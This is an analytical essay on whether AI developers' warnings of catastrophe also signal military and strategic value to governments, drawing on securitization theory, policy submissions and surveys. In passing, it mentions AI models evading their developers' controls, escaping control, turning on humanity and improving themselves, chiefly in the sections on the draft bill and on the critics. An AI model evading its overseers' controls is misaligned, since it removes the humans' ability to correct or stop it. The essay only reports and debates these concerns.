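# Do AI companies' warnings of catastrophe advertise their strategic value to governments?

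## How a warning of danger can also be a claim of strategic value

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. Unlike most sellers, these companies issue capability warnings, which are statements to the public and governments that their own products have, or will soon have, abilities that could cause mass harm.

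Critics make several versions of the advertisement argument, which holds that a warning about a dangerous capability also signals strategic value. They reason that a state will want to fund, protect and make military use of a company that can build something so dangerous. Some reply that the developers mean what they say and have growing evidence for it. Others think a true warning can draw in the security state without anyone intending it.

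Most of the warnings concern biology, computer security or superintelligence. In biology the worry is uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than with other available tools. In *Our principles* (April 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that very capable models might make it easier to create a new pathogen. In computer security the worry is that models will help people break into systems. In an announcement of 7 April 2026, quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Anthropic declined to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's capabilities had grown so much. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a June 2026 Anthropic essay on one route to superintelligence, models that are coming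 closer to improving themselves without human help.

AI companies also put their warnings into standing policies. After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which set out how they will find, measure and limit catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that they concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as cyber offence and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Plans for a loss of control over AI systems were far less detailed, and often amounted to a list of open research questions. Many frameworks require certain safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. A developer that announces a model has reached that level is therefore also making a claim about how capable the model is.

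### GPT-2 and the extinction statement

Developers were issuing warnings well before their models could do much damage. *Better language models and their implications*, which OpenAI published on 14 February 2019, described GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Fearing malicious use, OpenAI withheld the full model and released a much smaller version. The misuses it listed look modest now: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. It also suggested that governments monitor the spread and progress of AI more systematically.

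From May 2019 OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and shared the largest with selected partners. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers considered withholding the full model a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. By then Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, had built an open version of the model, and some researchers thought such copies made the withholding pointless. OpenAI published the full model that November. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* said the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse, although partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

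Altman now calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading OpenAI to release its models step by step so that society can adapt. Three of the seven people who wrote the 2019 announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, treats the GPT-2 and Mythos releases as stages in the growth of one business model. It says that talk meant to excite investors and real concern about catastrophe have long coexisted in these companies, each with its own believers.

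The second early landmark is a one-sentence statement published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) in the New York Times. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists many signatories with no frontier model to sell, including university scientists and scholars of pandemics and nuclear technology.

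Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared the moment to the years before the atomic bomb and said people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists were having then. He was asking for international cooperation. But the comparison is also uncomfortable, because the American government of the 1940s responded to physicists' warnings about an atomic bomb by building one.

### Dual-use abilities

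A technology is dual-use if it can serve legitimate or defensive purposes but can also be used to attack. Finding software flaws is the clearest example. If a model finds an error that the makers of a widely used program have missed, a defender who learns of it reports it so that the makers can repair it. A criminal uses the same error to break in and demand a ransom. An intelligence agency may keep it secret and use it to read a rival government's files for years. The model's work is the same in each case. So when a developer announces that its model finds flaws that experts have overlooked, it warns possible victims, such as hospitals, and also gives intelligence agencies a reason to contact the developer.

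Something like this seems to have happened with Mythos. According to press reports cited by The Cairo Review, the US National Security Agency was using the model by June 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, while Anthropic withheld it from the general public. The Cairo Review concludes that once a developer holds that a model is too dangerous for general release, it has conceded the main premise behind state control, which is that some abilities matter too much for a company to launch them like ordinary products.

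The term "dual-use" comes from export control. Max (2025) points out in *High vs. Low AGI* that it presupposes a harmless main purpose, with harm arising from an unintended second use. That assumption fits this subject badly, because an agency whose job is to break into foreign networks does not regard attack as a secondary use. The hazard in the developer's warning is what makes the model valuable to that agency, at least while the agency has the model and its rivals do not.

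How much a hazard overlaps with strategic value depends on the kind of warning. The overlap is nearly complete for offensive cyber operations, which many states carry out every day. It is smaller for biological weapons, because nearly all governments have renounced them by treaty and are officially interested mostly in detection, vaccines and knowing what an enemy might do. For superintelligence, the overlap is total in principle, since an AI that was better than people at nearly everything would also be better at strategy and weapons design, but officials cannot yet use a system that is only forecast.

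### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Dual-use explains why one ability can be both a danger and an asset, but not how a statement about danger moves a government to act. The most useful tool for explaining that is securitization theory, which Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde (1998) set out in *Security*. These scholars, part of what became known as the Copenhagen School, proposed studying how an issue comes to count as a threat to survival, and so to justify measures outside ordinary politics.

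The process begins when a securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces a threat to its existence. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can be an economy, a nation's identity or the planet's climate. If an audience accepts the claim, exceptional measures follow, such as secrecy, special powers, emergency spending or war.

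The declaration is a speech act, the philosopher J. L. Austin's term for an utterance that does something as well as describing something, such as saying "I do" at a wedding. But a declaration can fail. The 1998 book calls it only a securitizing move, and holds that "the issue is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such." The size of the harm does not determine whether an issue is securitized. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, notes that road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, yet societies accept the accidents as a fact of life and have treated terrorism since 2001 as grounds for mass surveillance and war.

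*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) stresses that a successful securitization shows only that someone portrayed the danger persuasively. The danger may still be real, so the theory should not be read as a way of debunking threats.

A company cannot declare an emergency or mobilise an army, but it can ask a government to act. Floyd (2020), in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors*, writes that arms manufacturers "request" securitization by naming threats in the hope that a government will take them up. Floyd thinks they sometimes very likely do so just to sell their products, and sometimes because they see a real threat. The dispute over AI warnings is largely about which of these motives is at work, and it is hard to settle because the request sounds the same either way.

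An arms maker names an enemy and offers a weapon against it, whereas a frontier AI developer names its own product as the source of danger and often says it threatens all of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts about AI from American government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found that the technical organisations mostly presented AI as a threat to all humanity. Some of the government texts named adversaries and called for urgent, exceptional action, while others described risks to be managed through regulation and monitoring.

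A warning that AI could harm everyone therefore advertises the technology's strategic value only if officials conclude that their country must have it before its rivals do. Officials may well reason that way, but they could also conclude that the technology needs safety inspections.

### The argument in five premises

With these pieces in hand, the advertisement argument comes apart into five claims:

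1. The warning describes an ability of military or intelligence use.
2. Officials read it as evidence of value as well as hazard.
3. That reading brings state patronage, meaning government contracts, funding, privileged access, legal protection or favourable rules that a company receives because officials think it strategically important.
4. Developers know this, and it shapes what they say.
5. The warnings go beyond the evidence.

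Premises 1 to 3 make up the weak form, which concerns only the effect of the warnings. Someone can hold it while believing that every developer is honest and every warning accurate. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, for instance, link talk of arms races and existential risk to faster military adoption. Someone who holds the strong form also accepts premises 4 and 5, and so accuses the developers of intending this effect and exaggerating the danger.

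Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. Premise 1 is usually the easiest to check, since one can read the warning and ask whether an army or a spy agency would want the ability it describes. The extinction statement of 2023 does poorly on this test because it mentions no particular ability. Premise 2 is about what officials believe, and they can learn what a model can do without relying on the warning, for example by trying the model themselves. If an agency buys a model because its own staff tested it, the warning may have added nothing.

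Premise 3 is a causal claim, and a warning in April followed by a contract in June is not enough to support it, because governments also buy plenty of software that nobody has called dangerous. A state that comes to see a company as vital may also decide to control it rather than become its patron. According to RUSI, giving the American government early access to new models can protect a developer from competitors and help it win public contracts, but the same government can also require companies to provide what they now offer voluntarily.

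Premises 4 and 5 are independent, though polemics often combine them. A developer could exaggerate in good faith, because people who work on a technology all day may overrate it. A developer could also choose, from several true statements, the one most likely to impress a defence ministry. Premise 4 requires both that the head of a large AI company knows governments like powerful technology, which is very likely, and that this knowledge changed what the company said, which is hard to show.

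For premise 5, a warning should be compared with the evidence available when the developer gave it. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater than that evidence supports, so a warning can turn out to be wrong without being inflated. In the case of GPT-2, the feared wave of misuse had not appeared by the end of 2019, and Altman has since disowned the worry. But in 2019 OpenAI had described uses it could imagine and had said that it was unsure. A critic can fairly say that the publicity exaggerated the product, but it is harder to say that OpenAI's written warning did.

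### Investors, distraction and favourable rules

Critics often conflate the advertisement argument with other complaints about the same warnings. Those complaints may be right, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

One complaint is that frightening claims sell the product to investors and the public. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) makes a version of this complaint about system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's training and failures. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included an alarming story about the model's behaviour but left out the human prompts and interventions that had helped produce it. Quanta suggests that a company would make its product sound scarier than it is because this is the best advertising there is. This advertising is aimed at the public, who marvel at the story and repeat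 it. It doesn't require any official to believe that AI has military value, so a company could profit from it even in a country whose government ignored it. A rise in a developer's valuation after a warning therefore does not support premises 2 and 3.

Another complaint is that warnings of catastrophe distract from other problems. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, begins with American cigarette executives, who decided in December 1953 to answer evidence against their product by calling for more research and so spreading doubt. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies defend themselves against unwelcome findings and regulation differently, by flooding public debate with future risks. This defence only requires lawmakers and journalists to be distracted, so it would work as well with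 a danger of no strategic interest to anyone. Vague dangers may even work better than specific ones, whereas a defence ministry would want to know exactly what the model can do.

The complaint about regulation is the most similar to this one and partly overlaps with premise 3. Regulatory capture occurs when rules meant to restrain firms come to serve them. Warnings might contribute to it in opposite ways. They might lead to demanding rules that large developers can afford to follow but small rivals cannot. Stelling and colleagues provide material for such a charge when they note that the European Union's AI Act, through its code of practice, and a Californian law now require developers to supply or publish safety frameworks, which makes documents the companies write themselves part of the law. Warnings might instead help to keep regulators away, which is how the Montreal AI Ethics Institute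 sees AI executives' talk of danger.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a more direct route to light regulation. When the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all framed their replies in terms of national security. OpenAI wrote of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". The paper argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, they treat a choice between reasonable policies as a question of survival, and the case against regulation becomes nearly irresistible.

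In that example, lighter rules for a developer count as state patronage, and support premise 3, if officials grant them because they think the country needs the developer. If the developer instead gets rules that suit it by lobbying skilfully or writing the standards, that is ordinary capture, which an industry with no military importance could also have achieved. The line about China presents a foreign rival as the danger and the American companies as the remedy, so it is not a capability warning either. Developers can tell a government outright that they matter to national security, and in these submissions they did, which leaves open how much the frightening claims about their own models add.

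## The case that warnings work as advertisements

The most detailed academic version of the critics' case is *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, published in April 2025 by Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. They take a question from nuclear engineering, "How safe is safe enough?", and argue that AI companies have taken over answering it.

In nuclear power, engineers estimated how likely an accident was and how many people it would hurt, and legislators and regulators then decided how much of that risk the public should bear. This procedure owed much to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on commercial reactors. He proposed a ceiling for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. Starr considered it a sign of an autocratic society if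 technical experts made the decision as well as the estimate.

Governments have not agreed on any such ceiling for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that developers and AI safety organisations have set their own standards instead, and defend them by claiming that the United States is in an arms race with China and that AI may threaten human existence. If losing the race could be fatal, delay looks more dangerous than an unreliable system. By that reasoning, an army should adopt AI quickly and accept faults it would not tolerate in other equipment.

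Khlaaf and West argue that the standard of proof falls too. Military engineers normally test a system for the job it will do. Under the strictest safety grade they tabulate, a system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times that someone needs it. AI developers mostly publish scores on general benchmarks, such as collections of puzzles, which Khlaaf and West call "a manufactured metric" that passes for proof of national advantage. A high score does not show whether a model will correctly translate an intercepted phone call in Arabic. Khlaaf and West cite press reports that Israeli forces used models for that purpose in Gaza, despite evidence that the models handled Arabic poorly.

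Developers also use terms from safety engineering. In that field, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Khlaaf and West complain that AI companies use the term for much vaguer assurances that a model will not cause a catastrophe. An official who knows the engineering meaning may approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

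Khlaaf and West describe two signals that developers send to defence officials: benchmark scores, which suggest national advantage, and engineering terms, which suggest compliance with military standards. Existential risk appears in their account as an excuse for haste. They do not treat warnings as a third signal, or argue that an official who hears a developer describe a danger concludes that the technology is worth having. They would presumably think that conclusion mistaken, because they hold that AI is a support function and not itself a weapon.

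The paper shows developers making claims and armies adopting models, but it does not show that a claim changed a decision to buy. Some officials resisted, including the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operational use. The paper's premise that neural networks cannot solve problems unlike those in their training data has become harder to defend, although Khlaaf has also raised technical objections to Anthropic's claims about Mythos. The point about fitness holds either way, since a model could be very good at finding software flaws and still be untested for choosing targets.

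### From danger to value

In 2023, soon after the extinction statement, the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark, a science magazine, that "doomsaying is great marketing". Calo argued that if scientists persuade the public that AI could end human existence, they also persuade it that their work is important, and that businesses and teachers who hear this worry about being left behind. American policymakers, he added, might reason that if AI is that powerful, they had better not invest so little or regulate so much that China gets there first.

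That is a brief version of the advertisement argument, made two years before Khlaaf and West. Calo was speculating about what policymakers might say, and named none who had said it. Calo knew many of the signatories and believed most were sincere, but thought market forces had almost certainly played a part as well.

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, makes the commercial version of the argument in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, joking that an AI that could wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. This argument doesn't depend on motive, but if sincere and cynical warnings sell the product equally well, the fact that warnings sell is no evidence of cynicism.

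In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour comes closer to explaining how the argument extends to governments. He uses the word "criti-hype", which the scholar Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour asks why people would keep building something that they give a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. He answers that they use the risk as their justification, arguing that worse people will build it if conscientious people do not. If the worse people are taken to be the Chinese government, the same argument gives a country a reason to support the company.

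In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, which Gilad Abiri quotes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to American national security within two to three years. He also argued that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries with different values. He thus paired the warning with a reason for the United States to keep developing AI.

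Still, industries do not usually advertise this way. Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear energy industry, where catastrophes are possible, always played down its risks. Kayser-Bril makes the comparison to show how new the AI companies' behaviour is, but it also weakens the advertisement argument. Nuclear companies depended heavily on governments, so they would have had every reason to describe catastrophes if that were a good way to win government support.

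The likely answer is that a reactor accident is of no use to anyone, whereas an army can use a cyberattack. But then the argument covers only warnings about abilities that an army could use. Telling a defence ministry that a model may escape its makers' control is more like warning it of a reactor accident, since few commanders want a weapon they might not be able to control.

### How a fear became a number

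Officials who believe that powerful models are dangerous need a way to decide which models count as powerful. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that the method officials chose gave large companies leverage, and its explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied.

The American government chose to regulate AI by computing power. President Biden's executive order on AI cited chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive cyber operations as its reasons, but its trigger was the use of more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetical operations to train a model. Export rules similarly set limits on chip performance. Computing power was a convenient measure because an inspector can count chips and audit a data centre but cannot measure what someone intends to do with a model. The "mirage" of the title is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much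 computing power went into building it.

Gupta and Reddie give two examples of dangerous systems that such a rule misses, neither of which needs anything like a frontier model. The Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, and runs them on hardware about 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is meant for training software to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

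The rule makes the owners of large data centres indispensable. They hold the assets that regulators measure, and outside evaluators often depend on whatever access the companies allow. The companies can also afford secure facilities and reporting staff, which a small laboratory often can't. Gupta and Reddie conclude that these companies gain power over which risks get attention and what kind of oversight seems feasible.

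They also describe how export controls drifted from security policy into bargaining over industrial advantage. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the "diffusion" framework, which sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. Within four months the department announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed exports of H200-class chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Because nobody had defined the harm that the controls were meant to prevent, the government could loosen them without showing that the harm had become less likely.

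This is useful but indirect support for the advertisement argument. It shows how fear of powerful models can benefit companies that spend heavily on computing, including companies that never issued warnings. The December decision helped a chip maker sell chips, and it went against what Anthropic had asked the government to do nine months earlier.

Gupta and Reddie's remedy is to define a weaponised AI partly by what it can do. A system able to design new pathogens, or to write attacks on software flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, would count as one whatever its developer intended. If a government adopted that definition, a developer that announced such an ability would be announcing that it had a weapon. That could bring regulation as well as buyers, because governments not only buy weapons but also license them and restrict who may own them.

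### The requests of March 2025

In early 2025, the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses AI companies' replies to illustrate the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that every month of extra speed does more for national security than any oversight could. Unusually among the critics, Abiri thinks the dangers are real, and argues that deregulation in the name of security will spread the means to make biological weapons and hasten AI that nobody can control.

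The replies from Anthropic and OpenAI show which danger each company linked to which request. Anthropic (2025) sent its reply on 6 March, and OpenAI followed a week later with one signed by its vice president for global affairs (Lehane, 2025).

| Company | Request | Danger it cited |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Government testing of powerful models, foreign and domestic | Models that could help people make biological weapons or attack computer systems |
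| Anthropic | Tighter controls on chip exports | China and other adversaries building powerful AI |
| Anthropic | Links with intelligence agencies and faster security clearances | Foreign theft of American models |
| Anthropic | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Developers moving abroad, where foreign powers could steal or disrupt their models |
| Anthropic | AI throughout federal work and faster military buying | None in particular; the reasons are productivity and national security |
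| OpenAI | Relief from state AI laws, with protection from liability | State rules that burden American companies more than Chinese ones |
| OpenAI | Easier chip sales to friendly countries, strict controls on China | The worldwide spread of Chinese AI |
| OpenAI | Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | Chinese developers who use the same works without restriction |
| OpenAI | Tax credits, loans, government guarantees and faster permits | Investment flowing to projects that the Chinese Communist Party backs |
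| OpenAI | Faster federal approval and custom models trained on classified data | China's use of AI in its administration, security services and military |

OpenAI's list is more ambitious, and almost none of it depends on a warning about OpenAI's own models. The models' dangers appear in one bullet point, which asks the government to give companies tools and classified intelligence to counter risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI justifies the other requests by competition with China. Lehane writes of copyright that if Chinese developers can train on everything and American ones cannot, "the race for AI is effectively over". The letter also proposes tax incentives for data centres and even a national security waiver to exempt them from environmental review.

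The public had been hearing OpenAI's warnings for years, so the letter may not have needed to repeat them. But the claim that a technology company is a national champion is older than these warnings. Abiri cites the notes that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a Senate hearing in 2018, when Facebook had no catastrophe to warn of. In them, he called American technology companies a key asset and said that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones.

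Anthropic's reply supports the critics' case better, because it invites officials to look for value in the same technology it warns them about. Anthropic forecasts that AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines could exist by late 2026 or 2027, and asks the government to treat the technology as "a critical national asset". It reports "concerning improvements" in the ability of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, to support parts of biological weapons development. In one sentence, it says that advanced systems could help adversaries do harm but could also give the United States strategic advantages. It then asks the government to test powerful models for their national security uses as well as their misuses.

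Anthropic, however, pairs its biological warning with a request for testing, and adds that the government should require developers to test for critical risks if the evidence shows that models pose them. It justifies its requests for electricity and federal customers by citing competition and productivity. It does not ask for relief from state AI laws.

Abiri blurs this difference by quoting Anthropic's call to eliminate "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment" as an example of companies pleading for regulatory relief. The original sentence continues "at the federal agencies". Anthropic wanted government offices to adopt AI faster, which would bring it customers. It was not asking for lighter rules on developers.

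Anthropic welcomed the finished Action Plan, published in July 2025. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, the company said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, including those on energy permits and federal adoption, though it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards. This overlap is weak evidence that Anthropic's submission worked as an advertisement, because OpenAI had also asked for faster permits and wider federal use. More importantly, President Trump had ordered the plan in January, before either company wrote its submission, and his order already made American dominance in AI the goal.

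### The draft bill of October 2026

The charge of regulatory capture became more concrete on 16 October 2026, when Politico published details of a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the draft would allow the government to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

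Those are the dangers that developers warn about most, so in this document, unlike OpenAI's letter, the warnings and the requests are directly connected. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives more of the terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The bill would also override some state AI laws, a step that OpenAI had asked for in March 2025 and Anthropic had not. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington would decide whether to halt a model.

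The angriest critics were people who take the warnings seriously. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and said it arguably made a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic had long argued that leading the industry would give it the influence in Washington to press for strong rules. Hashim thought the draft read as though the company's business interests had won. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had been openly advocating the same proposals since June. Within days, Anthropic promised to rewrite part of the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

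Anthropic says its products might help to kill large numbers of people, but it proposed a high bar for stopping them, which invites suspicion about its motives. A more ordinary explanation, which could be true at the same time, is that Congress and the president were reluctant to regulate and Anthropic proposed what it thought could pass.

The draft matters less to the advertisement argument than the uproar suggests. It is good evidence that commercial interests affect the rules Anthropic proposes, but not that they affect its warnings, since a weak bill would suit the company just as well if all its warnings were true. Any gain to Anthropic would also be ordinary regulatory capture, which does not depend on officials thinking a company is vital to the nation.

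### Critics who contradict one another

By September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying that the best American models were dangerous and needed independent testing before release, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had attended a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report by Garance Burke, examined what the companies had to gain from these warnings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told Burke that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight, shortly before elections and planned stock market listings. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

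De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, had found something similar in 75 safety documents from three chatbot makers, in which the companies presented themselves as responsible stewards, called for regulation selectively and left it unclear who would answer for failures. This kind of close reading can show how a company portrays itself, but not whether the portrayal persuaded governments.

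Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team and one of Burke's sources, objected that talk of existential risk pushes aside existing dangers such as military AI, which armies already use to kill people. This is nearly the reverse of the advertisement argument. On Shoker's account the warnings draw attention away from the military uses of AI, whereas an advertisement to a defence ministry would draw attention to them. Distraction might still help military adoption by keeping it out of public debate, but that would not involve persuading governments of AI's value.

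The critics object even more sharply to the idea that AI could turn on humanity. Calo wrote in 2023 that there was no obvious path from the models of the day to an AI with hostile intentions. Seymour, writing in 2026, says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the existential threat "nonsense with no basis in fact" in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* and compares it with failed predictions of famine and overpopulation. These objections do little to weaken warnings about cyberattacks, because people can use AI to carry out attacks even if it has no goals of its own.

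David Sacks, an investor and formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and of seeking regulation that would sideline its competitors, according to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, an Agence France-Presse report from June 2026. The French AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar argument. Sacks's accusation could be true even if the models are powerful. Regulation could plausibly sideline competitors, as Gupta and Reddie's point about the cost of compliance shows. Anthropic also told the government in 2025 that it might one day have to make testing compulsory, and compulsory testing would burden all developers, especially small ones.

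But these critics cannot all be right about what the companies want. Sacks thinks the warnings serve to bring in strict rules, and Lewis fears that they will do so whatever anyone intended. Abiri and Hashim accuse the companies of seeking loose rules. Kayser-Bril agrees with them and gives a European example. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the language of the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. A large company might like rules that are light for itself and heavy for newcomers, and compute thresholds could be designed to do this. Anthropic's draft bill, as Politico reported it, looks more like an attempt to limit what the government can do to any frontier developer.

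Sacks's response also counts against the advertisement argument. He was responsible for AI policy in an administration that wanted American dominance in AI above all, and he dismissed the warnings as scaremongering. Trump has gone further and called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China, while making deals that tie the American economy more closely to the success of Silicon Valley companies. Both men evidently think AI is enormously valuable, but they do not seem to have learned this from the warnings, which they say they do not believe. The best-known members of the intended audience have not responded as the argument predicts, though other officials, such as those in the intelligence agencies, may have reacted differently, and a politician can dismiss a claim in public and still be impressed by it.

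### Seventeen days

Much of the popular case rests on timing. In January 2026 Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay describing dangers that included rogue AI systems and the use of AI for mass destruction. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the timing "not coincidental" and the essay a "pitch deck". It adds that on the day Axios reported a new Anthropic research agenda about AI systems that build their own successors, the Financial Times reported that the company hoped to raise tens of billions more.

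Other critics have found the same pattern in other months. The Star notes that Anthropic and OpenAI sharpened their warnings about self-improving AI in June, around the time both announced preliminary filings for stock market listings. It quotes the academic Gary Marcus, who called their talk of a slowdown "pre-IPO marketing". The Associated Press made a similar connection in September.

These coincidences mostly show that the companies warn often and raise money often, so they reinforce one another less than they appear to. If a company published one prominent warning every 30 days, and the timing of its funding rounds had nothing to do with the warnings, a round would still come within 17 days of the latest warning 57% of the time (17 days out of 30). If the company issued a warning every two weeks, every round would. Nobody chose 17 days in advance as the interval that would count, and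 a critic could have written much the same article about a gap of five weeks.

A $30 billion funding round also takes time to arrange, so the investors had probably begun negotiating before the essay appeared. They could have learned more about Anthropic's prospects from its accounts than from the essay. The essay may have pleased them, but it seems unlikely to have caused them to invest.

If warnings are a fundraising tool, they should be more frequent before funding rounds than after them, and they should follow the company's need for cash more closely than they follow new models or test results. None of the articles compares periods to test this. The available history gives them little support, because the warnings came before most of the money. Serazio notes that the call for a pause in March 2023 preceded hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and since that year OpenAI has wanted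 an international authority that could limit the growth of AI capabilities.

Google can pay for its AI research from its other businesses, but the head of Google DeepMind still signed the extinction statement. Nobody from Meta's leadership did, though Meta is about as rich. A need for investors does not explain the difference between these two companies, but two are too few to settle anything.

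## The case that the warnings are sincere

Some technology executives may warn of catastrophe, and others not, because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives three arguments that the warnings are sincere. First, experts who don't work for the big AI companies are just as concerned as those who do. Second, the leaders now giving the warnings gave the same ones before they had companies to promote. Third, the warnings would be an "incredibly dumb" corporate plot.

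Alexander considers whether the warnings are a plot to sell the product, distract people from present harms, or bring in rules that only a few well-connected companies can satisfy. Alexander does not consider whether they might lead a government to want the dangerous technology for itself. The case therefore bears mainly on premise 4 of the advertisement argument, that developers know danger impresses governments and choose their words accordingly. Premises 1 to 3 concern only the effect of the warnings, so they could be true even if every executive were sincere.

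### Researchers outside the companies

Alexander's main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says the respondents had all published at leading AI venues. According to Alexander, most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance of AI leading to human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

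AI Impacts had already asked researchers in 2023 what probability they gave to "future AI advances causing" that outcome. The question sets no deadline, and it groups people who expect everyone to die with people who expect humanity to survive but permanently lose control of its future. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that 1,321 researchers answered it in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts also tried other wordings that year, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 2024 result is close to the top of that range.

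Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied to critics of the survey series that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its method. The results can depend heavily on who chooses to answer. When an audience at a Harvard event on AI risk answered a version of the same question, their median was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median.

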